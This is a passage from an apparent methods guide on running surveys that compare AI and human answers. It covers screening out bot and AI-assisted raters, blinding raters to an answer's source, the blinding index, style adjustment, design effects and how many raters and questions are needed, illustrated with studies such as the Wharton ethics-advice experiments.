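Here c is the share of bad responses. Suppose the public is evenly split between an AI answer and a human one, but 10% of responses come from software that picks the AI answer 90% of the time. The AI answer will then be picked in 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90, or 54%, of responses. With 1,000 independent ratings the margin of error is about 3 points, so the survey would show a statistically significant preference that the public doesn't have.

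The same formula gives the earlier result for random clicking, where one careless rater in five turned a true preference of 70% into 66% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50). Random clicking pulls the result towards an even split, so it can weaken or hide a preference but can't create one. Software, or raters who use chatbots, can create a false preference if their choices lean consistently one way.

Prevalence matters so much because if the software that favours the AI answer produced only 1% of responses instead of 10%, the result would be 50.4%, and nobody would notice. When researchers know roughly how many responses are bad but not which answer those responses favour, they can still calculate limits on the true preference. If the result is 54% and 10% of responses are bad, the true preference for the AI answer is 49% if all the bad responses chose it (44 / 0.9) and 60% if none did (54 / 0.9).

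Zhang and colleagues found that suspicious responses changed a survey result. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, with higher scores meaning more acceptable. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. People who use AI to complete surveys would naturally find it more acceptable, so this question was likely to show a large effect. None of these studies tested whether suspicious responses also favour AI answers over human ones.

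### A screening plan fixed in advance

Researchers should fix their exclusion rules, such as the pass mark in a pilot, before they see any ratings. They can register the plan privately and publish it after the survey, which keeps the tests secret from people who might evade them. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 4,000 planned participants, combines typing, pasting, tab-switching and self-reports into indices that its researchers specified in advance.

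The rules should match the strength of the evidence. A reasonable plan for a survey of 1,000 lay raters might be:

- Exclude duplicate accounts, and people who fail both of two attention checks.
- Flag people who paste in a written reason, copy whole items, follow a hidden instruction or finish impossibly fast. Exclude them from a second analysis, but keep them in the first.
- Take no action over a single tab switch or a well-written answer.
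- Have someone who can't see the ratings decide doubtful cases.

False alarms outnumber correct flags when cheating is rare, just as they do when faults in answers are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 raters are agents, and the tests flag all of them and also 2.4% of the people, the same rate as in Zhang and colleagues' in-person group. The tests would then flag 34 raters, 24 of them human. Researchers should therefore pay anyone whose case is doubtful. They should also tell participants in the consent form that the survey records their typing.

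Paying everyone regardless removes a deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had received a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies had approved all of them. The better remedy is for platforms to track warning signs across many studies, because a few people account for most of the assisted submissions.

Exclusions can also distort a comparison between groups. Ruben and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who couldn't remember whether the survey had attributed an answer to a physician or a chatbot. If one label is easier to remember than the other, the two groups will no longer be alike. It is safer to put attention checks before the groups receive different material. The report should state how many people each rule removed from each group. It should also give the age and education of those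 removed, because screening can make a sample less representative, as it did in Mercer's election survey.

The results should then appear with and without the exclusions. In an invented survey that followed the plan above, they might look like this:

| Responses included | Raters | Preferred the AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Without 50 who failed both attention checks | 950 | 58.4% |
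| Also without 90 flagged for possible AI use | 860 | 55.1% |

The careless raters split evenly, so removing them hardly changed the result. Of the 90 flagged raters, 81 chose the AI answer, and removing them cut its share of the vote from about 58% to 55%. The remaining raters still preferred the AI answer, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 58%. But some of the 90 were probably honest raters who preferred it, so the researchers should report both percentages and say how the flagged raters voted.

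## Hiding where an answer came from

Raters who read carefully and work unaided may still judge an answer partly by who they think wrote it. Blinding means hiding the answer's source from them. When a survey compares AI with professionals, raters shouldn't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer. When it compares chatbots, they shouldn't see a model's name or anything else that suggests how good it is, such as its price, release date or place in a ranking.

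Some surveys also conceal that AI is involved at all, because raters who know may try to work out which answers it wrote. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, let 286 American adults assume that people had written all the moral judgements they were rating, and told them the truth only afterwards. By contrast, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, told people in Britain that some of the legal advice came from lawyers and some from a language model, but in most of their experiments they didn't say which was which.

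### The routine steps

Even without labels, an answer's wording can suggest who wrote it. Three of the 18 AI answers used by Schneiders and colleagues opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". The researchers left these phrases in for two experiments that asked people how willing they would be to act on the advice, so some participants read a chatbot's claim to be a lawyer. They removed the phrases before a later experiment in which people guessed the source. Aharoni and colleagues removed phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets of texts because GPT-4 had started almost every answer that way.

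The survey software should randomly choose, for each rater, which answer appears first or on the left. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one rater in ten picks whichever comes first. If the AI's answer always comes first, it will win 55% of the time (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100), instead of the 50% it would win with random placement.

Both answers should also look alike on the page. Chatbots often write with headings, bold type and bullet points, while a doctor replying on a forum types one plain paragraph. Researchers can convert both answers to plain paragraphs in one font, unless the survey is also testing layout. If practical, the people who edit the texts or sort raters' comments shouldn't know the sources either.

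Published answers need extra care because raters can look them up. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. Raters could probably have identified Appiah's answer by pasting the dilemma into a search engine. Researchers can avoid this by commissioning new answers, as Schneiders and colleagues did from three lawyers. Otherwise, they can change incidental details in the questions, record when raters leave the survey page, and ask at the end whether raters had seen any of the answers before.

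### What labels do to ratings

The simplest way to test a label's effect is to put different labels on the same text. In *Me vs. the machine*, everyone read advice from ChatGPT, but half were told that another online worker had written it. People rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew it came from ChatGPT. Ruben and colleagues found a similar advantage for answers with a physician's name on them.

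The effect isn't always large. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. A label can also affect opinions of the author more than opinions of the text, as the title of another paper, *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, suggests.

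Meincke and colleagues tested labels on real competing answers. In their first experiment, people rated GPT-4's advice about as highly as Appiah's. For the second, they randomly assigned people from Prolific to three groups and analysed the choices of 642 of them. Each person considered five of the 20 dilemmas.

| Group | What people saw | What they chose between | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
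|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| B | The dilemma and both answers, with sources named | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| C | The dilemma and both answers, with sources hidden | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The percentages for groups A, B and C (72%, 53% and 46%) don't all measure the same thing, although Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, presents them as a steady fall in aversion to AI. People in group A chose an adviser, while people in groups B and C judged two finished answers. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person. The 19-point drop between groups A and B could therefore come from seeing the answers, from the change of question or from both, as Meincke and colleagues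 acknowledge.

People in group C found Appiah's answer more useful 46% of the time. They didn't know which answer was the AI's, so this figure doesn't show aversion to AI in any ordinary sense.

Only the comparison between groups B and C isolates the effect of the label. Both groups read the same answers and were asked the same question, but naming the sources lowered the AI's win rate by 6.9 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005) and large enough to change the winner. It may be an underestimate, because a programming error left out the attention checks planned for each dilemma, and careless responses tend to make real differences look smaller.

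Labelling each answer with its source could hurt the AI, help the human or do both. People in groups B and C also rated every answer from 1 to 7. In the researchers' statistical model, naming the sources lowered the AI's average rating from 5.05 to 4.90 and raised Appiah's from 4.94 to 5.18. In the first experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, people rated on a nine-point scale how confident they would feel acting on the advice. The lawyers' advice averaged 7.30 among people who knew the sources and 6.74 among those who didn't, while the AI's averaged 7.42 and 7.23. In both studies, the human's label seems to have mattered more than the AI's. The evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings in the Wharton study were exploratory and Schneiders and colleagues had just 50 people in each group.

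### Reputation and expectations

A model's reputation can also affect ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people from Prolific each use one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page describing the model they were about to use, a third saw one describing a better model, and the rest saw one describing a worse model. They then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

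People who expected a better model than the one they were about to use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. How people's opinions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how confident they had become in working with it. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change.

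Morabito and colleagues also report that the quality of the work depended on the model's real ability and was unaffected by how the model was described. The evidence that ability mattered is stronger than the evidence that the description didn't. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each level of real ability, and by 0.14 for each step in the description from undersold to accurate to oversold. The 0.14 increase isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so a moderate effect is still possible.

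The paper concludes that votes on public leaderboards partly measure how well companies manage expectations. That's a reasonable worry about surveys that name the model, but it applies less clearly to LMArena, where visitors vote before they see the names, and nobody in this experiment compared two anonymous models. However, Morabito and colleagues note that anonymity protects a vote only if users can't recognise the model from its writing.

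### Recognising an answer without a label

Raters can often tell which answer a computer wrote. In a study by Aharoni and colleagues, people rated ten pairs of passages. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. On average, people were right about 71% of the time, ranging from 58% to 82% across pairs. About 70% of them said that the two sources differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

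But before people were told about the AI, only seven (2.5%) suggested one when asked who had written the passages. The question offered three groups of students and "some other source", which may have discouraged that answer. Even so, recognising a chatbot's writing when asked to look for it is different from suspecting it while rating, so a survey should measure both.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected short justifications from 30 people and two now very old models from the GPT-3.5 family. The justifications were for choices in 60 scenarios, some of them moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Another 153 people read the justifications, guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for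 the older model's set and 71% for the newer one's.

Readers took short texts, typing errors and the word "I" as signs of a human author. Repeated wording from the question also helped them identify the models' answers. When asked whether an action was "appropriate", the models tended to begin by saying that it was or wasn't appropriate, and readers learned to associate the word with AI.

People agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. Yet in the most personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI's justifications than with the human ones. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI combined with a failure to give it credit. The bias is plausible, given the experiments with labels, but this study can't establish it because readers guessed the source themselves, and some may have guessed AI because they disliked the justification.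 Unlike ordinary raters, they also earned a bonus for each correct guess, which gave them a reason to look for signs of AI.

### The blinding index

Researchers can summarise raters' guesses in one number:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong. Suppose we ask 100 raters which of two answers came from AI, and 60 are right, 25 wrong and 15 unsure. The index is (60 − 25) / 100, or 0.35. We would expect this result if 35 raters recognised the AI answer, 50 guessed at random and 15 declined to guess, but it could also mean that most raters had a weak clue. With only 100 raters, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52.

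The formula comes from medicine, where researchers want to know whether patients could tell a drug from a placebo. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004) proposed such an index in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, calculated separately for each treatment. Surveys in which people judge one answer at a time likewise need separate indices for human and AI answers. If raters call 80% of answers human, whoever wrote them, the index is 0.6 for the human answers and −0.6 for the AI answers. Reporting only the 0.6 would suggest that raters could recognise human writing, when they couldn't tell the two apart.

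Applied to the studies above, the formula gives these results:

| Study | What people judged | Correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiders and colleagues | Legal advice, one text at a time | 59% | 0.18 |
| Garcia and colleagues, older model | Moral justifications, one at a time | 64% | 0.28 |
| Garcia and colleagues, newer model | Moral justifications, one at a time | 71% | 0.42 |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Moral judgements, in pairs | 71% | 0.42 |

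The 59% means something different from the other figures because participants in that experiment rated how likely each text was to be a lawyer's. It is the chance that they rated a lawyer's text higher than an AI's. None of the three studies offered "unsure" as an answer. All of them used models that are now out of date, so a survey team should measure the index for its own texts instead of assuming one of these values.

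### When quality gives the source away

A high index doesn't prove that raters knew the source while they were rating. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that their participants may have recognised the AI's passages partly by their higher quality. Similarly, patients in a drug trial who recover can guess from their recovery that they got the real drug.

Suppose 100 raters see no stylistic clues, and 70 prefer the AI's answer on its merits. If they all believe that AI writes better than people, each will guess that the answer they preferred is the AI's. Seventy will be right and 30 wrong, which gives an index of 0.40 even though nobody knew the source when they chose. If they all believe that people write better, the same preferences give an index of −0.40.

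Checking for bias by comparing raters who guessed correctly with those who didn't can mislead, because raters' preferences can influence their guesses. In the first version of this example, that is why everyone who guessed correctly preferred the AI's answer and everyone who guessed wrongly preferred the human's. A researcher might wrongly conclude that recognising the AI had made people like its answer.

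In 2010, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials dropped their advice on testing the success of blinding, partly because of doubts like these. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that the two common indexes of blinding, including the one by Bang and colleagues, have considerable weaknesses, and they propose a replacement.

The index is still worth reporting, along with evidence about what raters based their guesses on. Researchers can ask raters for their reasons, since "it used bullet points" suggests a guess based on style and "it was the better answer" suggests one based on quality. They can also look at guesses for pairs of answers that experts consider equally good, where quality is little help to raters.

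An experiment with labels can then show how much recognising the source could change the result. In the Wharton study, naming the sources moved the AI's win rate by about 7 points. If 35% of raters in a similar survey recognise the source, and recognising it has the same effect as being told, the result will shift by about 0.35 × 7, or 2.5 points. That could change which source wins if the AI's answers win 52% of the time, but not if they win 75%.

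### Making the answers harder to recognise

Making answers equal in length removes one obvious clue to who wrote them. This works best when researchers give every author the same word limit before they write, because cutting a finished answer can remove a necessary qualification. Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to use no more than 600 characters, and its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. They did not match the lengths more closely because they wanted answers like those real users get.

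Schneiders and colleagues chose not to equalise the answers' length or reading difficulty for the same reason. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the AI's 124, and the AI's sentences were harder to read by a standard formula. People were still more willing to act on the AI's advice when they didn't know its source. The researchers point out that this result could reflect a preference for complicated language.

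Having one editor rewrite every answer in the same style removes more clues about its source. The editor shouldn't know where the answers came from, and a specialist should compare each answer before and after editing to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Using a language model as the editor is cheap but risky, because it may correct a mistake in the human's answer or make both answers sound like a chatbot wrote them.

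Rewriting an answer can change what people think of it as well as whether they recognise it as AI-written. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's justifications and add typing errors. Readers then recognised the AI less often, though still more often than chance. They also no longer preferred AI justifications in the most personal dilemmas, but that preference had been clear only for the newer model, whose justifications were not rewritten. A survey that edits answers this way measures opinions of the edited versions rather than of the answers users receive.

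Meincke and colleagues avoided editing by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. This makes it fairer to compare the substance of the advice, but the result applies to a chatbot imitating a columnist, not to its default answers.

### Adjusting for style afterwards

Statistical adjustment leaves the answers alone and estimates what would have happened if their styles had matched. For length, a simple model is

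log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

where p is the chance that a rater picks the AI's answer, d is how many words longer it is than the human's, and b is the effect of each extra word. When the lengths are equal, d is zero and only a remains. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.003, the AI wins 60% of the time when its answer is 100 words longer, but only 52.5% when the lengths are equal. Researchers can add terms for headings, reading difficulty or tone.

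The adjustment works only if some pairs have similar styles. If every AI answer is at least 200 words longer than its rival, the 52.5% describes pairs that nobody saw and could be badly wrong. The model also corrects only for measured features, which is why a similar check in the law professors' study left part of the AI's lead unexplained.

The most serious problem with adjusting for length is that it can discount real quality. An answer about a new medicine may be 100 words longer because it lists the side effects. The adjustment treats a preference for that answer as a preference for more words, and so penalises the answer for being complete. Researchers should publish the unadjusted result next to the adjusted one.

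Asking raters to guess the source shows how often they recognized it, though it doesn't prevent recognition, and the question is easy to add to almost any survey. It has to come after all the ratings, because raters who see it after the first item will look for signs of AI in the rest. Aharoni and colleagues set a good example. They collected every rating, then asked who had written the passages, without mentioning AI. Only after that question, they revealed that AI was involved and asked people to pick out its answers.

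### Clear style as part of quality

A good objection to this editing and adjusting is that clear writing is part of a good answer. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reply gains little from its accuracy, and a chatbot's answer is more useful if it sets out the steps in a sensible order. Removing that advantage would leave part of the answer's quality out of the ratings.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. If researchers want to show that people find a chatbot's answers clearer or more helpful, style is part of what they are measuring, and they should leave the answers as users would see them. If they want to show that the chatbot gives sounder legal advice, a preference produced by tidy paragraphs is not evidence for that claim, and they should match the styles as closely as possible.

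Style and content can't always be separated, since choosing a gentler word can change the advice. But researchers can estimate how much each contributes by having an editor rewrite the AI's advice in the lawyer's style and the lawyer's advice in the AI's. If raters prefer the AI's advice in both styles, its lead doesn't depend on style. If they prefer whichever advice is in the AI's style, the lead comes mostly from the writing. That style is still an advantage for a chatbot whose job is to explain things, but it is a poor reason to trust the chatbot's legal advice.

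### When raters should know the source

Raters in a blinded survey don't know where an answer came from, but most users do. People who open ChatGPT know they are reading a machine's advice, and whether they follow it depends partly on what they think of machines. A hospital that wants to know whether patients will trust a chatbot on its website should therefore show them the answers with the label the website will use. Patients might react quite differently to "Written by AI" and "Written by AI and checked by a nurse".

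In the Wharton study, group A would be the most useful to a company deciding whether to launch an ethics chatbot, since people have to choose an adviser before they can read the advice. Group B shows how people judge the advice when they know who gave it, and group C shows how they judge the text alone.

Labeling answers with their source also has a weakness, because people may give the ratings they think they ought to give. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that some participants rated the lawyers' advice higher when it was labeled because trusting a lawyer seemed the proper thing to do. People's actual use of the advice would be better evidence. Morabito and colleagues also recommend asking people what they expect from a model before they rate it, so that the analysis can account for those expectations.

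When the budget allows, a survey team can randomly assign some raters to see the sources and others not, and report both results. For the Wharton study, the team would report that people chose the AI's advice 54% of the time when the sources were hidden and 47% when they were named. Specialists who check the answers for errors should stay blinded even if users will know the source, because who recommends a dose doesn't affect whether it is correct.

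## How many raters and answers, and how to compare groups

Hiding the source of an answer removes one kind of bias, but chance still affects the result. A new group of raters would give a slightly different win rate, and so would a new set of questions, because both are samples. If a thousand people compare a chatbot's answers with a columnist's on the same ten questions, the survey will measure quite precisely what people think of those ten pairs, but it will be weak evidence about any other question, since the ten may happen to suit the chatbot.

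*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, warns against analyses that ignore this second source of chance by treating the items tested as the only ones that matter. Sometimes that is reasonable, such as when a bank tests its chatbot on the ten questions its customers ask most. But most published claims are about a chatbot's answers in general, so the choice of questions adds to the error.

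### How much error each sample adds

Suppose R raters and Q questions are random samples, and the raters make N choices in total. The margin of error for the win rate is then roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(σq² / Q + σr² / R + σe² / N)

Here σq is how much the AI's true win rate varies from question to question, σr is how much it varies from rater to rater, and σe is the unpredictability left in each choice. The second Wharton experiment, which tested the effect of naming the sources, gives realistic values. Converting Meincke and colleagues' fitted statistical model to percentages gives a σq of about 15 points, a σr of about 17 and a σe of about 45.

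| Raters | Questions | Choices per rater | Total choices | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | ±9.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | ±3.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±5.2 points |

A thousand choices spread over 100 questions give a much better estimate than 10,000 choices on ten questions. With only ten questions, the margin of error would be more than 9 points even with a million raters.

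### The design effect

Choices by one rater tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes blunt advice will keep choosing the blunter answer, so ten choices by one person are less informative than one choice each by ten people. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of choices each rater makes and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same rater. Dividing the total number of choices by the design effect gives the number of independent choices that would be equally informative. This number falls from the total number of choices when ρ is 0 to the number of raters when ρ is 1.

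In the Wharton model, ρ is about 0.11. Ten choices by one rater therefore have a design effect of about 2, making them equivalent to five independent choices. Fifty choices by the same rater are equivalent to fewer than eight, and the limit for one rater is about nine (1/ρ), however many choices they make. Recruiting more raters is usually better than asking each rater to make more choices.

Different people's choices on the same question are also correlated, like the majority votes discussed earlier, and need the same correction. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ignoring such grouping can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. A factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine.

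### Modelling raters and questions together

A random-effects model can account for differences between raters and between questions at the same time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used one to analyze votes from seven people who compared pairs of stories, one by a "reasoning" model and one by its base model. The analysis treats each vote as the sum of an overall preference for one language model, the quality gap within that pair of stories, that person's leaning, and chance. It estimates how much pairs and people vary, and uses that variation to calculate how uncertain the overall preference is.

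The model accounts only for grouping that researchers specify. Two of the 20 dilemmas in the Wharton experiments are about Taylor Swift tickets, so they may not be fully independent tests of a chatbot's advice. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends one random effect for each cluster of related questions and another for each question within it.

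Random effects also don't make a convenience sample of questions random. The Wharton dilemmas came from one newspaper column between May and August 2023, so the model's interval applies at best to similar columns.

### The first Wharton experiment

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) first reported the experiment that preceded the one on naming sources. Raters saw a dilemma with two unlabelled answers, one by Appiah and one by GPT-4, and chose the more useful one. The three groups of raters were people from Prolific, MBA students at Wharton, and a panel of academics and clergy. The last column of the table shows the intervals from the 2026 journal version, converted into percentages for a typical rater and dilemma.

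| Group | Chose the AI's advice | 95% interval if choices were independent | 95% interval from the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 311 of 517 (60%) | 56% to 64% | 53% to 67% |
| MBA students | 135 of 263 (51%) | 45% to 57% | 43% to 60% |
| Experts | 61 of 110 (55%) | 46% to 65% | 34% to 75% |

The experts' interval more than doubles in width because only 11 people made the 110 choices. About 23 independent choices would give an interval that wide. We can't tell from this experiment whether experts like these prefer the columnist by two to one or the AI by three to one.

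The two versions of the study differ slightly. The working paper counts 12 experts in this part, but the journal version counts 11 because one of the 18 people on the full expert panel never responded. The journal version also gives 59.6% for Prolific instead of 60.15%, a difference of about three choices. Its odds ratio for the MBA students is 1.06 with an interval of 0.95 to 1.51, but the coefficient beside it implies a lower limit of about 0.75. The table uses the coefficient. None of this changes which results are significant.

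### Testing whether two groups differ

Only the lay people from Prolific showed a statistically significant preference for the AI's advice, but this doesn't show that the experts' preferences were different. The experts made about a fifth as many choices, and a smaller group can produce a non-significant result even when its preferences are identical to those of a larger one.

The right way to compare the groups is to test the difference between them. People on Prolific chose the AI 4.7 percentage points more often than the experts did. If all the choices were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −5 to 15 points. Combining the published intervals gives a much wider range, from about −17 to 26 points. Experts could therefore be more favourable to the AI than lay people, or much less favourable, and the experiment doesn't show that the groups agree.

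The MBA students illustrate better why the design effect matters. They chose the AI 8.8 points less often than people on Prolific. If all the choices are treated as independent, that difference is significant, with an interval of about 1 to 16 points. Allowing for choices that share a rater or dilemma widens the interval to about −2 to 20, so the difference is no longer significant. These calculations are rough because they combine separate models for each group, although all the groups drew on the same 20 dilemmas. The proper test would be a single model of all the choices, with a term for group.

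Maurer and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reran an earlier analysis of how ratings of texts vary with raters' characteristics. The original model had random effects for items but not for people. When they added those, every significant effect disappeared. Without random effects for people, researchers can mistake the habits of a few prolific raters for those of their age group or sex.

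Measuring a small gap between experts and lay people takes a large panel. Suppose the true figures were 60% and 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a survey would need about 1,530 independent choices from each group. With a design effect of 2, that rises to about 3,060 choices, or roughly 300 experts judging ten pairs each. For a gap of 10 points, 77 experts would be enough. A team that can find only a dozen experts should report their judgments without comparing them with those of lay people.

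### Averaging several ratings of the same answer

An overall win rate doesn't require an accurate score for each answer, because errors on single answers partly cancel out. But finding the worst 20 of 300 answers requires a fairly reliable score for each one, and one person's rating often isn't reliable enough.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps. *Power Contours* describes its usual purpose, which is to predict how much more reliable a personality or IQ test becomes with more questions. For raters, it is

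R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the ICC for a single rater, k is the number of raters who score each answer, and R is the reliability of their average. It assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored diabetes advice from a chatbot and from other clinicians. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272 for one rater. The formula gives 0.529 for the average of three raters, which matches the reported figure. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), single raters agreed more, and averaging two raters' scores raised the ICC from 0.57 to 0.73.

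Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A common target for the reliability of an answer's average rating is 0.8. In the emotional-support study by Chi and colleagues, the single-rater ICC was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement, so reaching 0.8 would take about 10 raters per answer for soothing and 46 for endorsement.

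The number of raters needed also depends on which answers the researcher wants to tell apart. In the diabetes study, the ICC was 0.272 for the chatbot's and clinicians' answers together, but 0.154 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians'. Much of the overall agreement was probably about which source was better. The subgroup figures are uncertain, but if the clinicians' figure is right, a researcher who wanted to rank the clinicians' answers against each other would need about 85 raters per answer.

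A study needs fewer raters if they are experts, but it still needs many. Afolabi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.50 for the average of ten lay people and 0.49 for the average of five physicians. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 40 lay people or 21 physicians. The comparison is rough because the two groups scored different qualities.

Adding raters makes the average more consistent, but not more correct. A panel of 46 lay raters would still miss the cases of endorsement that most lay people miss. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had an ICC of 0.087 on the limits of an AI's role. A panel of about 42 such psychiatrists would be needed for the average rating to reach an ICC of 0.8, and that average would still mix different standards.

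### More answers or more raters per answer

A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover one rating each of 1,000 items or 20 ratings each of 50 items. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to work out which is better. Starting from real human ratings, such as labels for toxic comments, they simulated two AI models, one that responded as people do and one that was slightly worse, and checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to detect the difference. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item.

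The answer depended mainly on how they scored the models. Accuracy measures only whether a model picks the label that most raters chose, while total variation compares the full spread of the model's responses with the raters'. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 95% of a model's responses do, the model gets full marks for accuracy but does badly on total variation.

The table gives the smallest budget at which the test reached significance, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

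| Ratings of | Accuracy: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, it was usually best to have one or two raters per item and spend the rest of the money on more items. The tweets were an exception, probably because a single vote is a poor guide to the most popular of 12 labels. In simulated data where one label was more common than the rest, the best number for accuracy rose from one rater per item for two labels to 10 for five labels and 80 for 12.

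Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. If three out of five raters prefer an answer, for example, the margin of error is about 43 percentage points, so we can't tell whether the answer divides people or nearly everyone likes it.

The larger numbers in the table need some caution. A budget of 500 ratings at 80 raters per item covers only six conversations, and 250 ratings at 240 per item covers a single tweet. That can be enough in a simulation where the worse model makes the same kind of error everywhere. But a real chatbot might be good at cookery and bad at tax, and six conversations could miss this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one pattern of errors and never tested their advice by collecting new ratings. The best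 number of raters per item also depended on the goal. For total variation, the designs that were best at reaching significance had dozens or hundreds of raters per item, but those with the narrowest confidence intervals had ten or fewer.

The original simulations also ignored that one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. On the toxic comments, where the same people rated a batch of 20, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot conversations, when the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy did not reach significance with any number of ratings up to 50,000. Korn and Welty's figure of about 1,000 ratings is therefore best treated as a minimum.

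Other studies also differ on how many ratings to collect per item, depending on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), from the same line of research, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document for half as many documents.

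Most surveys of AI answers report an average win rate, and for this the formula at the start of this section favours many questions with few ratings each. A claim about an individual answer, such as that 30% of people would find it offensive, needs many raters for that answer. Three to five raters per answer can be a poor compromise, since they use money that could pay for more questions but are too few to show how opinion divides on any one answer.

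### Claims of no difference

Knowledge at Wharton reported that ethics professors and clergy "could not tell" whether the AI's advice was more or less useful than Appiah's. The experiment actually found no significant difference, a result that a small enough survey will produce when comparing almost any two things.

An equivalence test can support a claim that two sources are about equally good. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test must then rule out both that the AI is worse by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

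In another part of the first Wharton experiment, raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. Across all three groups, the AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48 and a 90% interval from about −0.20 to 0.42. The researchers could have called the two equivalent if they had set a margin of half a point in advance, but not a quarter of a point, because the 90% interval must fit within the margin. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would make the test worthless, since some margin will always be wide enough.

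Claiming that the AI is *no worse* requires only a one-sided test. The 95% interval rules out a lead for Appiah of more than 0.26 points, which is fairly strong evidence about the raters as a whole but not evidence about ethicists in particular, because only six of the experts took part in the scoring.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If raters are evenly split, the team needs about 860 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI's win rate is between 45% and 55%. With a design effect of 2, it needs about 1,700. The experts made only 110 choices, which is far too few.

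### Planning the numbers

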